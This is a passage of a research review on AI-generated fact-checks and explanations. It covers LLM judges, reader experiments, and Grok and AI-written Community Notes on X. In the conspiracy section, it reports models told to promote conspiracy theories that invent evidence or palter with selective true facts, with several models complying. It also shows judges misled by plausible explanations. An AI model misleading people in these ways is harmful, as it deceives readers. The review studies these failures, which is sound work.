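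The dataset has a good safeguard against missing context. One annotator collects the evidence as questions and answers and chooses a label. A second annotator, who sees only the claim and those questions and answers, also chooses a label and writes the explanation. If the first annotator forgot to record that Alice had no opponents, the second would probably label the claim "supported", and the mismatch would reveal the omission. When the labels differ, new annotators repeat both steps, as happened for about a quarter of the claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded any claim on which the labels still differed, which may have removed some of the most difficult partly true claims.

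To measure agreement, a second set of annotators collected new evidence for 100 of the claims and labelled them again. Free-marginal kappa was 0.619 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.503. With four labels, chance agreement under free-marginal kappa is 25%, so the annotators must have chosen the same label for about 71% of the claims (0.25 + 0.619 × 0.75 = 0.71). Agreement was much higher than for the rankings, probably because the rules were detailed and the task was simpler.

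But these figures cover all four labels together. Only about 6.5% of the claims in the dataset are labelled conflicting or cherry-picked, so a typical sample of 100 would contain six or seven. The annotators could have disagreed about all of them and still agreed on most of the sample. The overall kappa is therefore weak evidence that people can reliably recognise a cherry-picked claim, or one that Snopes would rate Mixture.

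### The misleadingness score

Evaluations of several recent systems include a misleadingness score from 1 (not misleading) to 5 (very misleading). *REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to evaluate a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to make its explanations consistent with its verdicts. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate G-Defense, a system that breaks a claim into connected parts and argues for and against each one. Both papers define misleadingness by whether the explanation is consistent with the claim's gold label, the verdict that the dataset treats as correct.

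The score should penalize explanations that argue for the wrong verdict, but an explanation can also support the right verdict for a bad reason. If a model rated the bus post Mostly False and gave only the wrong month as its reason, the explanation would match the gold label and still mislead.

An example from G-Defense has a similar weakness. The claim was that Congress passed the 22nd Amendment, which limits American presidents to two terms, to keep Franklin D. Roosevelt from being re-elected. The system correctly predicted the gold label, "half". According to its summary, Congress did pass the amendment, but it is false that this was "solely" to stop Roosevelt, because the purpose was to limit all future presidents.

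The claim does not include the word "solely." Denying that stopping Roosevelt was the amendment's only purpose suggests that it may have been one of several. It can't have been, because Roosevelt died in 1945 and Congress passed the amendment in 1947. The system found these dates and included them in the more detailed reasons that accompany the summary, but someone who read only the summary could be misled. The score would not penalize the explanation for this, because the label is right.

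Two explanations in the REFLEX paper show that a reader can learn little from a correct "half-true" label. Both address the claim that health care reform would cut the American deficit by as much as $1 trillion over two decades. One contradicts itself by reporting official estimates of both a $1 trillion reduction and a $100 billion increase over the same ten years. The other, which REFLEX produced, gives a reduction of $143 billion over ten years and $1.7 trillion over 20. It is more coherent, but its figures seem to support the claim. Both end with the statement that the claim leaves out important details, but neither names any. An LLM judge (a language model that rates texts in place of people) preferred the second explanation and gave it credit for "noting omitted details".

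The labels in these evaluations are also too coarse for many partly true claims. Kong and colleagues reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to three by counting "barely true" as false and "mostly true" as true, so an explanation that presents a mostly true claim as completely true would match the claim's label. Their instructions allowed the model to use "half-true" both for partly true claims and for claims it had too little information to judge, although these mean very different things to a reader. They also left out AVeriTeC's conflicting or cherry-picked claims because the category was ambiguous, even though a measure of misleading explanations would be most useful for those claims.

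### How well do the scores hold up?

Both groups mainly used versions of GPT-3.5 to assign the scores, and then checked the scores in several ways. Wang and colleagues compared them with a second measure called discrepancy, which converts the labels false, half and true into 0, 2.5 and 5 and takes the distance between the system's label and the gold label. G-Defense had the lowest average on both measures, which they count as evidence that the misleadingness score is reliable. But discrepancy contains no information about the explanation, so at best the comparison can show that the scoring model detected wrong labels.

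The discrepancy and misleadingness scores don't always match, either. An older system that copies sentences from news reports had a discrepancy of 1.53, better than the 1.70 for GPT-3.5 working from the claim alone. But its misleadingness score was much worse, at 2.74 against 1.97. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its disjointed explanations. If so, the judge was partly scoring the quality of the writing, and might rate a well-written explanation of a wrong verdict as less misleading than it is.

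The REFLEX results suggest that this does happen. Kong and colleagues divided their explanations into two groups according to the type of adjustment they had made to the model, and compared those with right and wrong verdicts:

| Group | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment aimed at facts | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| Adjustment aimed at reasoning style | 1.89 | 1.91 |

An explanation for a wrong verdict is by definition inconsistent with the gold label, so it should score near 5. But these explanations averaged below 2, and in the second group they scored almost the same as explanations for right verdicts. The score is therefore flawed both because it is designed to leave out misleading details and because GPT-3.5 did not reliably apply it even to the verdict.

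Ten students also rated explanations of 30 claims. Their average misleadingness ratings for seven systems had a correlation of 0.95 with the judge's. The students and the judge therefore ranked the systems similarly, but they could still have disagreed about many individual explanations.

In the most careful human test in the REFLEX paper, three students compared two explanations of the same claim, shown in random order and without the models' names, and chose the more misleading one. They repeated this for every claim in the test sets of three datasets. In most settings, they judged the adjusted model's explanations as good as or better than those of the same model before adjustment, although the results were less favourable for Qwen-3, one of the two models.

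Their average kappa was 0.70, the highest agreement of any test described here. Choosing between two texts is easier than placing one on a scale, and it avoids the problem of some annotators being stricter than others. The definition also makes agreement easier, because the choice is nearly automatic when one explanation argues for the right verdict and the other for a wrong one. Agreement may be lower when both verdicts are right and the students have to compare the details, so the 0.70 doesn't show that people can agree about net impressions.

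### Can a language model do the judging?

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so many studies use LLM judges instead. Kong and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3.5 as a judge and gave it the claim, the gold label and the model's output, but no evidence. It could compare the verdict with the gold label, but it had to check any other statements from memory or accept them unchecked.

In one case from the paper, the claim was that the actor Tom Hanks is related to the children's television host Fred Rogers, which is true. Two explanations reached the right verdict, but both began by describing the world mourning Rogers' death in June 2020, although he died in 2003. The first explanation described the two men's paternal grandmothers as sisters. The second described Hanks' mother as a first cousin once removed of Rogers, then quoted Hanks recalling that his mother had called Rogers his great-great-uncle.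 An LLM judge identified errors in the first explanation but accepted the second's confident family history and quotation as reliable, describing that explanation as clear, accurate and "consistent with known facts".

A much larger experiment from October 2026 suggests that this is a general weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested 14 models that can interpret images. Each model saw an image, a question about it, a proposed answer and an explanation, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied only the explanation. The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, on subjects such as medical images and charts.

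| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plain justification, about the same effect as arguments that used persuasion techniques. Even wrong answers that judges had rated "definitely incorrect" without an explanation were accepted 36–39% of the time once they came with a plausible one, compared with 10% for empty text that only looked like an explanation.

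Overall accuracy hid most of the damage. It fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also stopped rejecting some correct answers. Cai and colleagues separate the two effects with measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

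c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means that the judge better distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. For the average rates in the table, adding a plain justification barely changes d′, from 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well they told them apart.

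Knowing the answer helped the judges reject wrong answers, but they still accepted some. On 70 easier questions, they gave the right answer themselves 93% of the time. They rejected 84% of wrong answers without an explanation and 77% of those with a persuasive one.

The newer models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although explanations misled Luna on a second dataset. Explanations most misled the models with downloadable weights, which researchers often use as judges because they are cheap. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, improved their average results, but the benefit varied widely. The conservative instruction increased one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and slightly reduced another's.

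These were questions about images, so the percentages don't carry over to fact-checks. A judge that scores fact-checks also has an advantage if it knows the gold label, because it can check whether the verdict is right. But it can't use the label to check whether the reasons are true or whether something important is missing. Without the evidence, it is in a worse position to judge these than the judges in this experiment, who could at least look at the image. Cai and colleagues recommend reporting results for correct and incorrect answers separately. The equivalent for fact-checks would be to test a judge on explanations that have the right verdict but are known to mislead, and report how many it catches.

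## Do readers believe a generated explanation when it is wrong?

Readers often believe wrong explanations. In experiments, people judged claims less accurately when an AI system gave a reason for its wrong verdict than when it gave only the verdict. Plausible explanations similarly led LLM judges to accept more wrong answers. Readers reject some bad explanations, and accurate ones also change their minds. But most of the experiments used claims that were plainly true or false, and explanations that defended the wrong verdict. Hardly any tested explanations that mislead with true statements.

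### What a reason adds to a wrong verdict

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of giving a reason separately from the effect of the verdict in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason. Everyone received both honest feedback and deceptive feedback, which called a true headline false or a false one true.

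The researchers generated the reasons with GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. They had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline, so they chose which verdict each explanation supported.

According to the paper's estimates, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72.

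Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This gap could arise even if falsehoods are no more convincing, because someone who already leans towards the right answer can move only a little when an honest explanation confirms it, but a long way when a deceptive one contradicts it. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

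Readers were less easily misled about false headlines when the reasoning was invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the stated reason were true. An example is the earlier explanation that called a battery claim true because the technology sector was advancing. Belief ratings for false headlines were 0.35 points lower with invalid deceptive explanations than with valid ones. Giving a reason had added about that much on average, so an invalid reason may have been little more persuasive than no reason. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. People seem to have noticed bad arguments for a false headline more readily than bad arguments against a true one.

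People who did well on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Trust in AI made people more likely to follow a wrong verdict given without an explanation, but it did not significantly change how much more an explanation swayed them.

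These effects may be larger or smaller with today's models. Current models write more fluently than GPT-3, which could make a wrong explanation more convincing, but they also make fewer mistakes. Danry and colleagues also discarded explanations that were repetitive or less closely related to the headline, so their results are a better guide to how a well-written wrong explanation can affect readers than to how often readers will see one.

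### Right and wrong explanations compared

An explanation can save readers time or mislead them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool people, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

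People who read an explanation judged 74% of claims correctly, about the same as those who read the passages themselves (73%) and well above those who saw only the claim (59%). They also took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the average hides a large difference between claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and those it got wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
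|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Ten passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than if they had guessed. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

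Still, correct explanations raised accuracy by 26 percentage points compared with the claim alone, a larger effect than the 14-point drop from wrong ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. The claims here may have been so hard that people started close to guessing, which left plenty of room for a correct explanation to help.

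People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (41% of cases). One jokingly worded claim was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called it false and then confirmed both facts, and a reader pointed out that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. An explanation made entirely of true statements, such as the invented one about free buses that left out the closed bridge, may not contradict itself, and readers then could not catch the error in this way.

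Si and colleagues also showed readers two arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. This raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that GPT-3.5 had judged wrongly, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. Readers now had to decide which argument was right, and both could be persuasive.

The dataset labelled one of these claims false, although it was partly true. The claim was that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees, led them to four World Series titles and ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. Only the rank was wrong; he was fifth. The argument for the claim combined accurate details about his career with the false rank, and some readers believed it.

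Whether two arguments are better than one depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of correct verdicts, the table gives these expected accuracies:

One explanation: 87*p* + 35(1 − *p*)

Arguments for both sides: 73*p* + 56(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is 0.6, so a single explanation does better on average if the model is right more than 60% of the time. Compared with reading the passages, the threshold is about 70%. If the model is right 95% of the time, a single explanation would lead to about 84% accuracy, compared with 78% for the passages.

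This assumes that people would trust a better model's explanations just as much and find its mistakes just as convincing. The estimates are also rough, since only 16 people saw each format. But they suggest that relying on a good model can be sensible overall, even if readers accept most of its mistakes.

### How wrong and unsure verdicts did harm

A system can also do well on false claims and still not help readers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this with ChatGPT 3.5 in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw no fact-checks, one saw fact-checks by people, one saw ChatGPT's, and a fourth could choose whether to open ChatGPT's for each headline. Within each group, half the participants were asked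 whether they believed the headlines and the other half whether they would share them.

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. Overall, it gave the right verdict for 21 of the 40 headlines. These are the results for belief among people who always saw its fact-checks:

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in the share of people who believed them |
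|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9 points |
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −13 points |

Both significant changes were in the wrong direction. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened. Readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. This result comes from only two headlines, so it could be specific to them.

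ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve discernment, the difference between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed. Discernment fell by 4.5 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Fact-checks by people raised it by 18 points, almost entirely because readers believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks had left most of the true headlines in doubt. The comparison also mixes the effects of accuracy and labelling, because DeVerna and colleagues told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT but did not name a source for the others.

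People who chose to open ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even those ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-checks may not have caused this, since people may have opened them mainly for headlines they already found plausible.

A hurried reader could confuse an unsure verdict with a partly true one, because both leave the claim somewhere between true and false. A chatbot should say when it is unsure because it hasn't found the evidence, so that readers don't take its uncertainty as a sign that the claim may be right.

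### What makes an explanation sound authoritative

Readers who can't check an explanation have to judge it by other signs, such as its tone. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. One of the false statements was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

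Liao and Sundar conclude that a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the assistant as a machine that can't use judgement. The assistant gave only false information, so the experiment can't show whether the style also makes accurate answers more believable. If it does, readers would trust both accurate and false answers more without getting better at telling them apart. The option to check the information reduced its credibility only among people who used that option.

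In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, a 2026 experiment, 433 people in China rated the credibility of short posts about health and food, some accurate and some based on common rumours. A red label stating that AI had generated a post made accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible.

The researchers suggest that the label makes people assume the content is objective, which they call a "heuristic trust trap" in The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. That would explain why the label raised ratings for false posts, but not why it lowered them for accurate ones. The accurate posts had been chosen because people found them credible, and the false ones because people mostly didn't. If the label made readers less sure of their first impression, ratings for both groups would therefore move towards the middle.

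Agreement between explanations can also make them seem reliable. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, had GPT-4o write two kinds of explanation for claims about COVID-19. One discussed the wording of the claim, such as whether it was emotional or vague. The other discussed who had made the claim and in what setting. In the first experiment, 213 people judged eight claims each:

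| Explanation | Correct judgements | Usefulness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | not asked |
| Wording only | 73% | 4.4 |
| Speaker and setting only | 71% | 4.6 |
| Both, in agreement | 85% | 5.7 |
| Both, in conflict | 61% | 4.8 |

Two conflicting explanations helped people no more than having none, but people found them more useful than a single explanation that did help. Finding explanations useful was therefore a poor sign of being right. In a second experiment with 231 people, accuracy was 69–78% when the explanations agreed and 22–35% when they conflicted.

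Agreement between GPT-4o's two explanations was also a poor sign that its verdict was right. Among the claims it assessed while the researchers prepared the experiment, its final verdict was correct 44% of the time when the explanations agreed and 87% of the time when they conflicted. Two explanations from one model can repeat the same mistake. Neither kind used here compared the claim with evidence, and a speaker's record or emotional language can't establish whether a statement is true.

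These results don't settle whether "What's true" and "What's false" sections confuse people, because Gong and colleagues left out partly true claims and did not show readers a verdict. Also, when their explanations conflicted, one had to support the wrong answer, whereas both sections of a segmented explanation can be right because they cover different parts of the claim.

### Persuading people for and against conspiracy theories

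Conversations with a chatbot can change beliefs more than a short explanation does, and in either direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

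The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two but required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False statements when arguing for | False statements when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
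| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for a theory as when it argued against one. People rated its arguments for the theory as stronger, and their trust in AI increased more after those arguments. They considered the model about equally unbiased either way. However, very large changes were more common after arguments against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people given those arguments moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those given arguments in favour.

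The accuracy instruction made the model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its ability to argue against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't really argue for it and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but belief rose by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect. The weighted average is 0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.3 points, close to the overall figure of 4.6.

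Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model's failure to follow its instructions. By this rough calculation, though, weaker arguments in the conversations where it did follow them mattered at least as much, lowering the effect from 11.9 to 7.6 points. The conversations where the model didn't comply lowered the effect by another three points.

The fourth experiment used newer models, again with permission to invent evidence:

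| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three models complied in most conversations, so a newer or more capable model doesn't necessarily refuse to mislead. Among those three, the model with the smallest share of false statements had the largest effect. This suggests that counting false statements is a poor way to measure how misleading a conversation is, though it doesn't prove that falsehoods are unnecessary, because the models differed in many other ways.

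In the first experiment, people who had heard arguments for a theory then had a second conversation, in which another model rebutted the false statements. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came immediately, and the second model was given the full transcript and told that the first had tried to mislead, a warning that readers of an ordinary fact-check don't get.

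### Did the remaining persuasion rely on true statements?

Even with the accuracy instruction, belief in the conspiracy theories rose by 4.6 points. Only 5.9% of the model's supporting statements were clearly false, so most of what people read was accurate. Costello and colleagues found that arguments for the theory still raised belief in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate statements in each experiment. The increase was 10.7 points with the safeguards removed, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 with the accuracy instruction.

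They conclude that the model appears to have paltered, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selected facts. But nobody randomly assigned people to conversations with only true statements, and the most accurate conversations may have been about different theories from the rest. A few false statements could also have accounted for much of the persuasion. The automated fact-checker rated each statement separately, so its scores don't show which true statements gave a false impression.

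The other experiments provide even less evidence about true but misleading explanations. Danry and colleagues tested explanations for wrong verdicts but did not report separate results for those made only of true statements. They do give a hypothetical example, in which a chatbot argues that vaccine production drives climate change by naming two real production processes, although there is no evidence that either causes significant emissions. DeVerna and colleagues, like Si and colleagues, grouped explanations by whether the verdict was right, not by whether the reasons were misleading. Liao and Sundar used false health information.

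An experiment on fact-checks would need at least three explanations of the same partly true claim: a complete one, one that contains a false sentence, and one that contains only true sentences but leaves out the decisive fact. The conspiracy experiments suggest that the third version would mislead many people, but they don't show whether it would mislead more or fewer than the second.

### Accurate explanations change minds too

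The same willingness to accept an AI system's evidence lets accurate explanations correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied people who already believed a conspiracy theory, with average ratings of about 80 out of 100. In their first experiment, 1,290 people discussed their theory with GPT-4, and the researchers varied one feature of the conversation at a time:

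| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and arguments was the only change that clearly made the model less effective. In that version, the model still rejected the theory but relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, which were much less effective than explaining what was wrong with the theory. The groups were too small to rule out modest differences between the other versions.

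In a second experiment, some people received a single message from GPT-5.2 instead of a conversation, which is closer to a written fact-check. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, 14.6 after a conversation, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject. But the message addressed each person's own reasons for believing the theory, which a published fact-check can't do.

People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still about 11 points among those with fairly low trust. Readers were therefore responding to the content as well as its source, which is encouraging only if the content is accurate and complete.

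Correction by an AI system may also not teach people to spot falsehoods themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real or fake over a month. They did 21% better on average while discussing the items with an AI system, but by the fourth week their performance on new items without its help had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small, but if the result holds more widely, people who rely on generated fact-checks could become less able to notice when one is wrong.

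## How do generated fact-checks perform in public use?

Generated fact-checks reach the public in two main ways on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Anyone can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true, and Grok answers publicly without anyone reviewing the answer first. A language model can also propose a Community Note, a short correction that appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

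### Asking Grok

People have been able to call on Grok in replies since March 2025. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 requests from the first three months. In about 18% of them, people asked Grok to verify something, and in another 37% they asked for information. The answers came quickly but usually reached few readers besides the person who asked.

*Fact-check?* has more recent figures. It uses a 10% random sample of requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". The sample has 47,899 requests, so people must have made nearly half a million in two months. After removing deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, the researchers had 29,294 posts that at least one person had questioned:

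| Community Notes on the questioned posts | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote a note | 24,729 | 84.4% |
| Someone wrote a note, but X displayed none | 3,597 | 12.3% |
| X displayed a note | 968 | 3.3% |

Grok answered 30,390 requests about these posts, or roughly 30 for every post with a displayed note. Its median answer took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Most of these posts therefore had an answer from Grok but no displayed note.

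Grok rated 40% of the posts it answered about as true, 38% as false and 20% as mixed, and it declined to judge the rest. The mixed verdicts are hard to interpret because they include noncommittal answers as well as answers that a claim is partly true. Perplexity, another AI system that searches the web, checked a sample of the posts with mixed verdicts and found the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 cases it could resolve. Some of those 100 posts may have fairly been rated mixed because they combined an accurate central claim with a faulty detail, but in other cases Grok may have cast doubt on something true.

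Grok's verdicts aren't always clear. Two people each sorted 100 of its answers into true, false, mixed and declined. When both chose true or false, they agreed 99% of the time, but across all four categories they agreed only 84%. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was mixed. Other readers probably also differ about how much of a claim Grok has confirmed.

Readers also get little help in checking the answers. Only 30% of them named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% gave no evidence.

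The best comparison of Grok with professional fact-checkers uses an older version, Grok-3. According to *Fact-check?*, Renault and colleagues had three fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Snopes and PolitiFact agree with each other far more often, perhaps because they can choose claims they are able to settle, while Grok's users ask about anything.

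### AI-written notes compared with human ones

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), describes the most productive of these systems, the Community Writer. The researchers work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. In June 2026, their system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human-written proposal.

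To find out how such notes compare with human ones, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system skipped 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and 7% because it had too little evidence. Li and Bakker compared its notes with those that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings:

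| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Rated helpful and displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |

X displayed the human notes more often, but they had a head start. People can write a note at any time, while an AI writer must wait until enough users have flagged the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and X's scoring formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

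Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Their display rate was also a little higher, but that difference could be due to chance. When someone rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note won slightly more often than the human note, at 16% against 13%.

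The advantage also depended on the raters' politics. X estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and Li and Bakker used these estimates to group raters as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. They counted a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. By their estimates, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. These results suggest that AI notes do better than human notes with the left and centre, and about equally well with the right. Li and Bakker's conclusion that AI notes do better across the political spectrum seems too broad.

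Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. These are the main reasons they gave when they did not find a note fully helpful:

| Reason | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |

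The AI notes did better than the human-written ones on tone and sources. But when raters found fault with a note, they were about as likely to call it incorrect or incomplete whether a person or a model wrote it.

The AI notes' clearest weakness was that people often considered them unnecessary. The system tended to read posts too literally and corrected jokes, satire and personal opinions. It also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, probably because it had no specialised tools for detecting fake images. It did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful.

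### What human feedback changed

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes produced up to early May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact, added context or criticised a source. It rarely adopted subjective judgements about whether a post deserved a note under X's policies. This is encouraging for partly true claims, because other people can supply the missing context. In the free buses example, someone who lived in the town could have told Grok about the closed bridge.

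Raters generally found notes more helpful as they were revised, although some versions scored lower than the one before. Scores improved most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, especially suggestions from more active contributors. The evidence for this is fairly limited, because only 285 revisions had both an adopted suggestion and a score for each version. Some of the overall improvement could be due to chance, because Grok replaces badly rated drafts more readily, and an unusually low score is likely to be followed by a higher one.

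Despite the revisions, X displayed Collaborative Notes less often than notes written by people or AI systems alone. De and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of ratings. Most Collaborative Notes covered posts that had no other notes.

### Would raters catch an accurate but misleading note?

Raters would catch some misleading notes, but the system depends on someone noticing the problem. Its scoring formula works roughly like this:

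Predicted rating = overall average + rater's usual generosity + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last part accounts for people who like a note because it suits their politics. The helpfulness score is the approval that remains, so a note must appeal to people with different viewpoints to score well. This is a good defence against one-sided omissions, because raters have a reason to object if a note leaves out a fact that helps their political side.

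Rating by people of different political views is a much weaker defence against an omission that neither side knows about. Suppose the post about free buses received this note, with a link to the council's announcement: "The buses became free in April, not March." The note is accurate, neutral and well sourced, and people of any political view could find it helpful. Only a rater who knew about the bridge would have a reason to tick "missing key points". A large crowd may include such a person, but half the AI notes in Li and Bakker's study had 22 ratings or fewer.

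Raters often tick that box, so they do look for omissions, but neither the ticks nor accuracy checks can show how many they miss. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others, which found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. Those notes also date from before X allowed AI writers.

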